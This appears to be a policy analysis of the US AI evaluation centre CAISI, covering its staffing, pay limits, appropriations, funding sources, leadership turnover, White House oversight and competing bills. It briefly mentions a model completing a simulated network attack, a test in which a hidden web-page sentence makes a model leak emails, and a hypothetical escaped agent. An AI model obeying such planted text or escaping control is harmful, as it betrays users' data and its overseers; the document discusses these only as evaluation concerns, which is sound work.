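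A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack on a company's computers in 6 of 10 attempts. We estimate the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model started inside the network, which nobody was defending. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. An earlier version finished 3 of 10, but this test alone can't show that the newer one is better. We don't know whether either version could attack a well-defended network.

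## Staff and money

To report that a model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, an institute needs an engineer to build the simulated network, a statistician to calculate the uncertainty in the result, and someone to write a version that newspapers can print. An institute without regulatory powers can't charge developers a compulsory fee for this work, so it can hire only as many people as its government or supporters will pay for.

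### The posts

An institute of 60 people might divide its staff as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Post | Number | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Test engineers | 21 | Build tests, run models and find the settings that bring out their best performance |
| Cyber specialists | 10 | Design simulated networks and judge whether results would carry over to real ones |
| Biology and chemistry specialists | 8 | Write questions that need expert knowledge and run trials with volunteers |
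| Statisticians | 4 | Decide how many runs a test needs and how much its result proves |
| Writers for lay readers | 3 | Turn results into reports that a legislator or a journalist can use |
| Liaison with deployers | 5 | Find out what hospitals, banks and agencies need to know, and explain results to them |
| Operations | 9 | Handle contracts, security, law and agreements with developers |

These proportions are close to those in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo that proposes a much larger American centre. It gives technical research 40 to 60 percent of the staff, security work such as testing for weapons risks 25 to 35 percent, policy 10 to 15 percent and support 15 to 20 percent. But its policy staff are leaders, risk assessors and people who deal with other agencies and countries, and it lists nobody whose job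 is to talk to a hospital or write for the public.

Writers and liaison staff are easy to leave out because an institute can run tests without them. But when a hospital later asks whether a model can safely summarise blood test results, nobody is responsible for answering. Statisticians are also easy to undervalue. If an engineer plans 20 runs of a test that needs 80, the institute pays for runs that can't answer the question the test was designed for.

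An institute can borrow some of the specialists it needs from other agencies. IFP expects the US centre to work with the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests that need chemical, biological or nuclear expertise. The centre would then need fewer biologists of its own but would have to wait until another agency's biologists were free.

### Pay, clearances and ties to laboratories

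Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, compares federal and industry pay in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The top salary on the General Schedule, which covers most federal staff, was $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at AI companies earned more than $500,000. An agency can add a bonus of up to 25 percent, or 50 percent if the government's personnel office agrees, but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. An engineer on the top salary would reach that limit with a 28 percent bonus and still earn about half the industry median.

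An institute doesn't have to match industry pay for every post, since statisticians and writers usually earn less than engineers who can train a leading model. Some engineers will also accept lower pay to work on national security or to test models before anyone else sees them. But a sense of duty may not be enough for an engineer whose mortgage is based on a $500,000 salary.

Slow hiring makes this worse. Under ordinary federal rules, agencies must rank candidates in a prescribed way before they can choose one. The personnel office has let agencies skip most of these steps for technical AI posts until 2028, but the America First Policy Institute thinks attracting good candidates is harder than selecting them. It also says diversity programmes and career bureaucrats put people off, but its evidence for this is much weaker than its evidence for the pay gap.

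Some staff need a security clearance as well. A new tester waiting for one can build hacking tasks from public information, but can't help with a secret test of nuclear knowledge. The wait may also lead candidates to take another job that starts sooner.

Candidates may also have financial ties to the companies they would test. Somebody who leaves a leading developer for the government may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. If the shares are likely to rise, selling them could cost the candidate more than the lower salary does. The rule is still a good one, because a tester who owns $2 million of a developer's shares has a reason to find its new model harmless, and readers could reasonably doubt the result.

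The US centre's recent history probably also makes hiring harder. Officials have stopped it from publishing much of its work, and the administration has dismissed a director. The limits on publishing may deter scientists who want to publish more than the pay does.

### Special pay, secondments and fellowships

The simplest remedy is to pay some people more. IFP suggests that the centre hire senior researchers on NIST's special pay scales for scientific and senior staff, which go above the General Schedule. The personnel office can also grant "critical position pay", which can exceed the $250,600 limit. The America First Policy Institute proposes a new category of "Highly Qualified AI Experts", based on one the Pentagon already has. Each agency could hire up to 20 of them outside the usual rules on hiring and pay.

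Twenty such people could transform a small institute, but they can't do all its work. The House bill to put the centre into law limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it because he didn't yet know the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

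Another remedy is to hire people on short terms. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre should be able to recruit talented people "for tours of duty". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he thought this would take more money.

The government has several ways to arrange a tour of duty:

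- Universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres can lend staff to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the two sides can share the cost.
- The Pentagon can bring in staff from private companies for a fixed term, a scheme that the America First Policy Institute wants to extend to AI posts in other agencies.
- The US Tech Force, which the personnel office announced in December 2025, places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in agencies for one or two years.
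- Special government employees can work up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs.

The Tech Force seems the most promising way to recruit junior engineers. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Most large agencies can expect a team of 30 to 40 fellows. A team that size would help the centre greatly, but many other offices in the Commerce Department also want engineers, and the agency has to pay the fellows' salaries.

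Short terms waste some of the money. If a fellow needs three months to get a clearance and two more to learn how the tests work, a one-year term leaves seven useful months, or 58 percent of the time. A two-year term leaves 19 months, or 79 percent. When the fellow goes, the institute also loses their knowledge of why a test failed last year, unless permanent staff have written it down.

Part-time staff from industry are the riskiest choice. An engineer could work for one developer from Monday to Thursday and test a rival's unreleased model on Friday. Even if she were honest, she would find it hard to forget what she had learned. The institute could have her test public open-weight models or improve its software, but it shouldn't give her access to a competitor's unreleased model. The same rule would suit seconded staff who expect to return to a developer. A bill in the U.S. Congress has one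 section on expanding the authority to hire technical experts and another on certifying and auditing temporary fellows, so some legislators seem to recognize that broader hiring powers and checks on staff belong together.

### What Congress has provided

US budget years start on 1 October, so the 2027 budget year began in October 2026. Accounts of the centre's funding often mix money it can spend with amounts that are only proposals. Only appropriations provide money, since an authorisation just permits Congress to provide it later.

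| Sum | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | Enacted |
| $10 million | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026 | The two years have ended |
| $27 million or $28 million | President's request for 2027 | Not enacted |
| $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation in the House committee's bill | Passed by the committee in June |
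| $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | Authorisation in the Great American AI Act | Discussion draft |

IFP counts half the loan towards 2026, which gives a budget of about $15 million. According to FedScoop, the centre's annual appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years. Over that period, models went from struggling with apprentice-level hacking tasks to completing an attack on a simulated company.

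Congress provided $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement as a whole in 2026. In a letter to the House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations put the centre's share at $10 million. The other $45 million pays for AI work elsewhere in NIST.

Sources also differ slightly on the president's 2027 request for the centre. IFP gives $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives a rise from $11 million to $28 million. The extra money would pay for work such as testing commercial models for cyber and chemical or biological threats and analysing Chinese models. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, which could hurt the centre's work if it relies on the measurement experts who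 lose their jobs.

The House bill's $20 million a year is less than the president requested. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew this too, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted a higher figure, but not one that might endanger the bill. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have supported the increase. The House Science Committee then approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 with the $20 million unchanged, although both parties seem to agree that it is too low.

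Obernolte got his larger figure into the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would give the centre $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal limits. Even if Congress passed the draft unchanged, the centre could not spend the money until Congress appropriated it.

None of the 12 annual spending bills for 2027 had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. A stopgap law keeps the government open until 11 December. It holds most programmes at their 2026 levels, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The White House budget office has asked for exceptions to a further stopgap that would last until 31 March. The examples of these exceptions in Akin's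 *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) include a Moon programme and submarines, but not the centre.

The summaries of the draft 2027 spending bills give figures for NIST but not for the centre. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give NIST $1.3 billion, 29.6 percent less than in 2026. Much of that cut is to projects that members of Congress had requested for particular places, and without those the cut is about 13 percent by NIST's figures. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give NIST $1.1 billion.

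A stopgap can hold back an institute even if a larger budget follows. At a rate of $10 million a year, the centre gets about $2 million for the 72 days to 11 December, and would get about $5 million for the six months to 31 March. If Congress then granted the full $28 million, the centre would have $23 million left to spend in the following six months. It could buy computing that quickly, but it would struggle to hire and clear dozens of people. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) warns that stopgaps generally prevent agencies from starting new programmes and may also lead them to slow hiring and delay contracts.

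The loan has now ended. Unless some of it is unspent, the centre has about $10 million a year, a third less than IFP's figure for 2026. Of the centre's funding, the loan had the clearest benefit for deployers, because it was partly meant to ensure the "secure and effective adoption of AI across the federal government".

A second loan would be hard to get. Both chambers propose only $5 million of new money for the whole fund in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The agency that runs the fund began requiring borrowers to repay at least half of new loans in February 2024, and has given priority to full repayment since May 2025. Repaying even half of its $10 million loan would take half a year's appropriation from the centre. Lofgren offered an amendment on reimbursing loans at the June meeting but withdrew it.

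### How much larger the British budget is

Comparisons put the UK institute's budget at six, eight or ten times the American one. The Federation of American Scientists' memo gives the highest of these, describing the centre's budget as "roughly one-tenth" of the British. The ratios differ partly because writers divide by different American numbers. If the British institute spent the equivalent of $90 million a year, that would be:

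- nine times the $10 million appropriation;
- about eight times the $11 million base in NIST's budget documents;
- six times the $15 million that includes half the loan.

Figures for the UK institute's funding also vary. The Federation of American Scientists lists its initial funding as £100 million, or about $125 million. That is 12.5 times the American appropriation of $10 million, but start-up funding isn't the same as an annual budget. Changes in the exchange rate can also move the ratio by about 1 even if neither government spends more.

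IFP instead compares spending as a share of each government's total budget. If the United States spent the same share on its centre as the UK does, the centre would get $850 million a year, about 57 times its $15 million. This is some evidence of how much the two governments care about the work, but not a good measure of what the work costs, since a simulated hospital network, for example, is no more expensive to build for a larger country.

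These ratios don't show how many more people the British institute can employ. If a British post cost two-thirds as much as an American one, a budget six times as large could pay for nine times as many staff. It would pay for fewer if the British institute spent a larger share of its money on computing or grants to outside researchers. The most useful comparison of capacity to do the work would be how many engineers at each institute have access to unreleased models.

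### Rebuilding the $84 million estimate

IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. A limited version, with basic tests and standards but little capacity to work with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million. IFP reached these figures by listing the centre's tasks, speaking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing the centre's staffing with that of institutions such as the UK institute.

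It assumes that each post costs about $350,000. That is the top General Schedule salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8, to cover benefits and NIST's other internal costs. The four areas of work then cost $52.0 million:

3.5 + 24.6 + 13.7 + 10.2 = 52.0

This comes to about 149 posts at $350,000 each. IFP adds leaders and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff, then 10 percent for other overheads. It then adds 10 percent of that total for contracts and grants, and 8 percent for computing.

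| Step | One support post for every ten | One for every six |
|---|---|---|
| Four areas of work | $52.0 million | $52.0 million |
| Leaders and support staff | $5.2 million | $8.7 million |
| Overheads, 10 percent | $5.7 million | $6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants, 10 percent | $6.3 million | $6.7 million |
| Computing, 8 percent | $5.0 million | $5.3 million |
| Total | $74.2 million | $78.7 million |

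(The columns may differ from the totals by $0.1 million because of rounding.)

Both totals fall $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million. Reaching $84 million with the same percentages would take about 36 leaders and support staff, or one for every four technical posts. IFP may have applied its ratios to more than one support team. One leader for every ten technical staff and one other support post for every six would give a total of $85.5 million, which is close. IFP's published explanation doesn't confirm this or rule it out, though IFP also provides a spreadsheet with each cost.

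The difference matters less than the assumption about pay. If the average salary were $250,600 and everything else rose in proportion, the $84 million would rise to about $108 million. At the industry median of $500,000, it would be about $215 million. Both figures are somewhat too high, because office costs don't rise with salaries. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate is too low for senior engineers and too high for administrators.

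The same percentages give a rough idea of what smaller budgets could buy. With overheads, contracts and computing included, each post costs about $454,000.

| Annual budget | Posts, including support |
|---|---|
| $10 million, the 2026 appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million, with half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million, the House committee's bill | 44 |
| $26 million, IFP's limited version | 57 |
| $28 million, NIST's figure for the 2027 request | 62 |
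| $84 million, IFP's full version | 185 |
| $100 million, the Great American AI Act draft | 220 |

The centre's actual staff numbers may differ from these figures, because some staff may cost less or be on loan from elsewhere. By these figures, the president's request would cover the 60-person institute described earlier, while the House committee's bill would pay for fewer than three-quarters of its staff.

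IFP probably overestimates how much the centre can save on engineers once its first tests are built. It expects the centre to hire many engineers at first, then move them to other work because the tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". AISI's short hacking tasks were nearly no longer useful within about three years of its founding. If a test lasts two years, the engineers who built it will soon have to start on the next one, and the cost of building tests will never fall much.

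Computing may be less of a problem. The estimate includes about $5 million a year for it. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so that would pay for about 60,000 such runs. Newer models can use far more tokens, though, and human experts would still have to examine the interesting results.

Secure computing accounts for much of the gap between IFP's estimate and others. The Federation of American Scientists' memo estimates that a larger centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The memo calls for a facility with no connection to outside networks that could resist attacks by foreign governments, so that the centre could hold the weights of unreleased models. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that trained one of Meta's Llama models, so the spending would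 be more for security than for processing power.

An institute that tests models on the developers' own servers could do without such a facility. It would avoid the risk of losing the weights but would have to accept the developers' limits on what it could examine. The memo suggests starting with computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories, which seems sensible before spending $155 million on a building.

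### What deployers and the public would get

Most of IFP's $84 million would go towards informing officials. Some of that work would also help deployers, and a much smaller part would help the public.

| Area of work | Cost and approximate posts | Use to deployers or the public |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million, 10 | Indirect, through better official decisions |
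| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million, 70 | Tests for backdoors and resistance to attack; standards for safe use |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million, 39 | Results for open-weight and other models; reports of attacks on banks and utilities |
| Sharing findings, shaping standards and working with industry | $10.2 million, 29 | Meetings, shared advice and help in securing AI systems |

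Deployers would lose some of the most practical help if the centre received only $26 million. It could do little for the AI-ISAC, the proposed network for sharing warnings, and couldn't add AI incidents to industry's response standards. It would still run its core tests on new American and foreign models, so officials would learn that an attack was possible, but a water company might not find out until it was attacked.

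The public gets even less attention. IFP wants the centre to exchange findings with "civil society", but doesn't mention regular reports for ordinary readers. A team of five writers would cost about $2.3 million at IFP's rates, less than 3 percent of the full budget. For roughly the same sum, the centre could employ five people to answer questions from hospitals, charities and small firms. On a budget of $28 million, both teams would take about a sixth of the money, and the centre would have to give up ten engineers or specialists. An institute therefore has to decide whether to run more tests or help more people understand the ones it has run.

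Some of the technical work could serve two audiences at little extra cost. If engineers build a test of whether emails planted by an attacker can hijack an AI agent, the government can use it to check software before buying it, and the centre can publish the results for everyone else. Publishing would take a few weeks of a writer's time. The centre would also need permission to publish, which extra funding would not secure.

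### Who pays

The source of an institute's money affects how long it can plan ahead and whom it might be afraid to offend.

| Source | Stability | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Usually continues, but can freeze or lapse | Ministers and legislators may punish unwelcome findings |
| Money moved from elsewhere in the agency | Lasts while its managers approve | The institute competes with its colleagues |
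| Contracts with other agencies | Depends on each customer | The customer chooses the question and may want a convenient answer |
| Fees from developers | Depends on how many take part | The company being tested pays the tester |
| Philanthropy | Depends on a few donors | Donors may favour the risks they care about |
| Gifts from industry | Depends on company profits and goodwill | Donors may expect gentle treatment |

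Appropriations should pay for the core staff because that money doesn't come from companies that sell models. They have also been fairly steady, with the centre receiving $10 million in each of three years despite a change of government and a new name. However, Congress votes on them annually, and the 2027 stopgap shows that a planned increase can be delayed for a long time. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line. This would make it easier to offer an engineer a three-year job, and harder for managers to quietly spend the money on something else.

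NIST could give the centre more money without waiting for Congress. IFP says NIST's leaders can decide how to spend about 70 percent of the account that funds its laboratories. To raise the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million, they would have to move $74 million, almost 9 percent of the $843.9 million that the laboratory programmes received in 2026. Other laboratories would lose that money while also facing the cuts in the president's request. The Commerce Department has a separate fund, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year, for one-off expenses. It could pay for secure computers but is poorly suited to salaries, which continue after the money runs out.

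Other agencies can buy tests from the centre. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, could pay for the centre's engineers to compare chatbots that answer patients' questions, and other hospitals would benefit if the contract allowed publication. IFP considers such contracts a stopgap that wouldn't support even its limited version of the centre. They would also pull staff towards whichever agency had money to spend that year, so a small agency with a serious problem might have to wait while the centre worked on a large agency's minor one.

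Fees work well for some public bodies. The House spending bill gives the Patent and Trademark Office $5.16 billion, all of it covered by fees. But inventors have to use that office to get an American patent, whereas developers can release a model without having CAISI test it. A fee would give them one more reason not to take part. An established laboratory might readily pay $500,000, but a start-up would not, and the Chinese developers whose open-weight models CAISI has tested had no reason to pay for the criticism. A compulsory fee would solve these problems, but an institute that could impose one would be a regulator.

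The proposed EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept money from philanthropists and companies. IFP thinks the foundation would suit fellowships and industry partnerships, which benefit from more flexible money than Congress usually provides. IFP would still want appropriations to fund the core work. The bill has already failed to pass in one Congress, so the centre can't count on the foundation's money.

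A donor can influence an institute without asking for a favourable result. A philanthropist who fears that AI will escape human control might pay for ten fellows to study that problem. Their work could be excellent, but the institute might end up with ten people on loss of control and one on bank fraud. A developer's gift is more awkward, because if the company pays for three fellows through the foundation and one of them then tests its new model, readers may doubt a good result even if the test was fair.

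Some rules would reduce these problems. The foundation could pool all donations, publish the donors' names and the amounts, and let the institute choose the fellows and their projects. It could also limit each company's share to, say, 5 percent of the pool, and keep donations from funding tests of particular models. Philanthropists and companies could then pay for training, workshops and free testing software. If a donor left, the institute would lose some useful projects but could still pay the people who test that donor's models.

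## Independence, legal footing and place in government

An institute with enough money and good engineers can still mislead its readers if ministers, developers or intelligence services influence what it tests or reports. Ministers can dismiss its head, developers can withhold their models, and intelligence services hold secrets that some tests require, so they often don't need to give an order to have this influence.

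### Ministers, developers and intelligence services

Ministers have the most direct control over the institute. Suppose a government has just bought a chatbot for every job centre. A minister could tell the institute to spend the spring testing Chinese models instead of the chatbot, and nobody would learn how often the chatbot gives wrong advice about benefits. If the institute had already tested it, the minister could hold back the report or have an official soften the summary. Staff who expect this may drop the test themselves, without any order that a journalist could find.

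Similarly, in June 2020 the White House placed two political appointees with no public health background at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the Associated Press' *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info*. The administration had already been vetting the agency's science through the White House budget office, and had shelved its detailed advice on pandemic reopening. CDC officials couldn't say how much the two appointees had changed the agency's work. Outsiders would find it even harder to tell whether ministers had altered an institute's report.

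Developers influence an institute by controlling access to their models. Staff who hope to test a company's next model might put off a test that the company is known to dislike, such as one that checks whether its chatbot encourages problem gamblers. This matters less for open-weight models. It also matters less if several developers take part and the public knows which ones, because a company that left after a bad report would attract attention.

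The US centre also depends on developers politically. The Hindustan Times article on the publication halt reported in June that OpenAI and other companies had talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to AP. Even if OpenAI sincerely values the centre's tests, the centre would find it awkward to publish a damaging report on a company lobbying for the centre's survival.

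Intelligence services have knowledge that a civilian institute can't easily check. If a service writes the questions for a test of an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons and marks the answers, the institute has to trust the questions and the marking. The secret hacking benchmark in Trump's June order raises the same problem, because the NSA will tell developers and researchers its verdicts only "as appropriate", according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

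An intelligence service may also have its own use for a result. If a model finds a flaw in a foreign phone network, the phone company would want to fix it, but the NSA might want to exploit it. Relying on secret knowledge can narrow an institute's work, because intelligence officers know a lot about weapons and hacking but have little reason to ask whether a chatbot misreads blood tests.

### Three heads in four months

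AP calls the US centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but no statute protects that independence. The centre's leadership in 2026 shows how little protection its independence had.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer, and some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. It was fair to object that he might favour his old employer, but CAISI could have kept him out of Anthropic's tests, and his background was presumably known when he was appointed. His removal is evidence that the head could be dismissed at will. The evidence for the motive is much weaker because it comes from unnamed officials.

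His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said his appointment had been interim from the outset. If that is true, his departure isn't evidence of political pressure, though the department had an interest in making it look orderly.

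Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but AP reported in early November, more than 15 weeks later, that the centre still didn't have one. Raman probably has more influence with the commerce secretary than the head of a small centre would. But he is also responsible for NIST's laboratories, which face cuts in the president's budget request. A test report that angered the White House could cost them money too, so he has more reason than most to be cautious.

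### Reporting to the White House

In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre, according to CNA, which cited a report by The Information. The three senior officials who were to move to the White House in October would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

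In November, AP added that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. AP cited two unnamed former government officials and didn't identify the office. It may have been describing the October plan or a wider arrangement.

The informality is itself a problem, because a formal transfer would leave a document that Congress could read and question. Under an informal arrangement, the staff have two sets of superiors, and if a report never appears, each set can blame the other.

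A White House official told The Information that the move was made because poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Events in June support this. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the administration lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models within the month. Fall had held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but his centre's tests seem to have had little influence. A national security memo that month also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. Testers who work close to officials might at least stop them from misreading a result.

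AP reports that some people expect closeness to the president to bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. Kratsios has told Congress that the centre needs more resources, and he is better placed than most to argue for them inside the White House. The arrangement also differs from the CDC's, because the testers are moving towards the politicians rather than the reverse.

The early evidence for this view is poor, however. Kratsios and Cairncross had apparently been co-managers for about two months when the security memo left out the centre and Cairncross told it to stop publishing. The effect on funding is harder to judge, since budgets take longer to change. Transformer mentioned in July that the centre would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary testing standards, so its influence may have grown out of public view.

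Even if closeness does bring influence, officials would benefit from it far more than anyone else, because others, such as hospitals, gain nothing from White House briefings they can't read.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

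The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it is expected to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

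Nobody has explained publicly what the force means for the centre. When AP asked about the centre in November, the White House replied that Trump had formally established the force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

The two bodies seem to overlap, since the centre's mandate makes it industry's main contact in government for testing and the force coordinates dealings with the same companies. The force's membership could also affect the centre. Kupor's office can approve higher pay for scarce specialists, which might make it easier for the centre to hire engineers. But Ferguson's agency can take companies to court, and a developer might show the centre less if it thought the results would reach Ferguson.

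Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence is some evidence against this, since the FTC's work includes consumer protection. But an intelligence chief leads the force, and none of the four known leaders is from the Commerce Department or NIST.

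### Three legal designs

The House science committee approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. The full House had not voted on it by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said then that Congress might combine it with related bills for a vote in December.

The U.S. Senate has its own bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. CAISI+, the larger centre described in the Federation of American Scientists memo, is only a proposal. The House column below describes the 16 June draft that went to the committee.

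| Provision | House bill | Senate bill | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test American and adversary models for security risks; support voluntary standards | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, through 17 listed functions | Test for large-scale risks; warn the president in emergencies; carry out and fund safety research |
| Publishing test results | The director may publish them | No general rule; the head of NIST may publish combined, anonymous figures from confidential material | No rule for individual results; annual reports to Congress |
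| Information from companies | Secret unless the company consents; governments may not use it to regulate the company | The company decides what is confidential; only the company and the centre may see it | No rule |
| Appointing the head | The commerce secretary appoints a director within three months | No separate head; the director of NIST is in charge | No rule |
| Removing the head | No rule | No rule | No rule |
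| Access to the White House | A place in White House discussions of AI policy; assessments can go directly to security and science officials | No special access | The head is the president's main adviser on AI risks, with power to call emergency meetings |
| Regulatory power | Ruled out | No new enforcement power | None at first, but officials would study whether it needs some |
| Duration | Five years | No end date in the section on the centre | Five years, then permanent for core functions |

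The duties in the three proposals would serve different audiences. The House bill is mainly about national and economic security, so officials and large developers would benefit most. The Senate bill would help deployers more, because it would have the centre meet agencies and companies twice a year to share methods. The Senate bill also includes work that has little to do with dangerous models, such as listing jobs for which people need AI training. CAISI+ would mostly serve the president. None of the three requires a regular report for ordinary readers.

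Under the House bill, the director "may" publish an assessment but has no duty to, so he would have no legal ground for resisting a superior who told him not to. The bill therefore wouldn't have prevented the halt in June. A stronger clause might require publication within 60 days unless the assessment contained a usable attack or classified information. It could also require the director to tell Congress how many assessments he had withheld and why.

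Under the House bill's confidentiality rules, the centre needs a developer's consent to publish information that the developer provided. Suppose the centre tests an unreleased model and discovers that a hidden sentence on a web page makes it leak emails. A lawyer could argue about whether the centre needs consent to publish this, because the centre made the discovery itself using a model the developer provided. The question doesn't arise with an open-weight model that the centre downloads. The centre could therefore end up publishing freely about Chinese open-weight models and very little about closed American ones, which would make readers more suspicious of its comparisons.

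The same bill would forbid federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. This ban would encourage companies to be candid, and it might have given Anthropic an argument against the June export controls if officials had relied on what the company told CAISI. But a developer could also tell CAISI about an escaped agent and then object if a regulator acted on that report. The regulator would probably have to get the facts from another source, such as the victim.

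The Senate bill would protect developers even more by limiting confidential material to the company and the centre. Read strictly, that limit would stop the centre from passing the material to the White House or the NSA. It might also stop the centre from giving CISA the details it needed to warn a water utility. If three of the centre's officials sat in the White House and reported to its staff, a court might have to decide whether they still counted as "the Center".

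None of the designs would have protected Burns. The House bill calls for a qualified director but sets no fixed term and doesn't require a reason for dismissal. It sets a deadline for the first appointment but not for later ones, so an acting head could stay indefinitely. The Senate bill would make Raman's double role permanent, unless he chose to delegate it. CAISI+ would give its head a prestigious title and direct access to the president, but a president who disliked the advice could presumably replace the adviser. A four-year term and a duty to give Congress written reasons for any dismissal would make removal more embarrassing, though still possible.

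The House bill's strongest provisions give the centre access to senior officials. The White House would have to include the centre's director in its interagency discussions of AI policy, which might have prevented the centre's exclusion in June. The director could also send findings directly to the National Security Council and the science adviser's office. This would give the centre some of the benefits of being close to the White House while its staff stayed at NIST. CAISI+ goes much further by letting its director contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. These powers would make the director hard to ignore, but they would also make it much more tempting to replace the director with a loyalist.

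Both bills would leave the centre unable to regulate. The Federation of American Scientists wants the White House to study whether the government needs more authority. This could include subpoenas for information about incidents or access to models for safety tests, though compulsory access would make the centre a regulator.

The time limits differ too. If Congress passed the House bill in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would end in December 2031, less than three months into the last budget year for which the bill authorises money. CAISI+ would also start with five years, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, would review it after three. The National Academies would separately study whether its science was sound. Neither bill's provisions for the centre include such a review, which is a pity, because it could find weak tests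 that ministers and developers were both content to leave in place.

### Where to put the centre

Both bills would keep the centre inside NIST. The House draft would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it an agency of its own. The secretary would have to send any such study to Congress. The Great American AI Act draft would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would also give it the job of licensing auditors. Two sources told Transformer that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments.

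One reason to move the institute out of the Commerce Department is that the department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with publishing bad news about a profitable industry. The department also administers export controls, so a developer may worry about what happens to its test results. But any department has its own interests, and the Pentagon would find it at least as hard as Commerce to seem neutral, since it buys AI.

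| Home | Developers | Deployers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A long tradition of voluntary work with industry | Other test programmes and standards experts are close by | A civilian body can publish, if its superiors allow it |
| Separate Commerce body | A head with more standing, but in the department that controls exports | Could lose daily contact with NIST's experts | A separate budget is easier to follow, but the head is closer to a politician |
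| Energy Department | Security expertise and an existing supercomputing agreement with AI companies | A good fit for power companies, less so for hospitals or charities | More work would probably be secret |
| Body outside ministries | Would need its own clearances and protection for trade secrets | Could specialise in local or neglected needs | Greatest freedom to publish |

The Energy Department is the best home for tests that involve nuclear secrets or stolen weights. NIST better suits a small developer or a housing charity that wants advice on a repairs agent, and as a civilian body it has fewer reasons to classify its results. The centre could also stay in Commerce and borrow the Energy Department's computers for some tests, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests.

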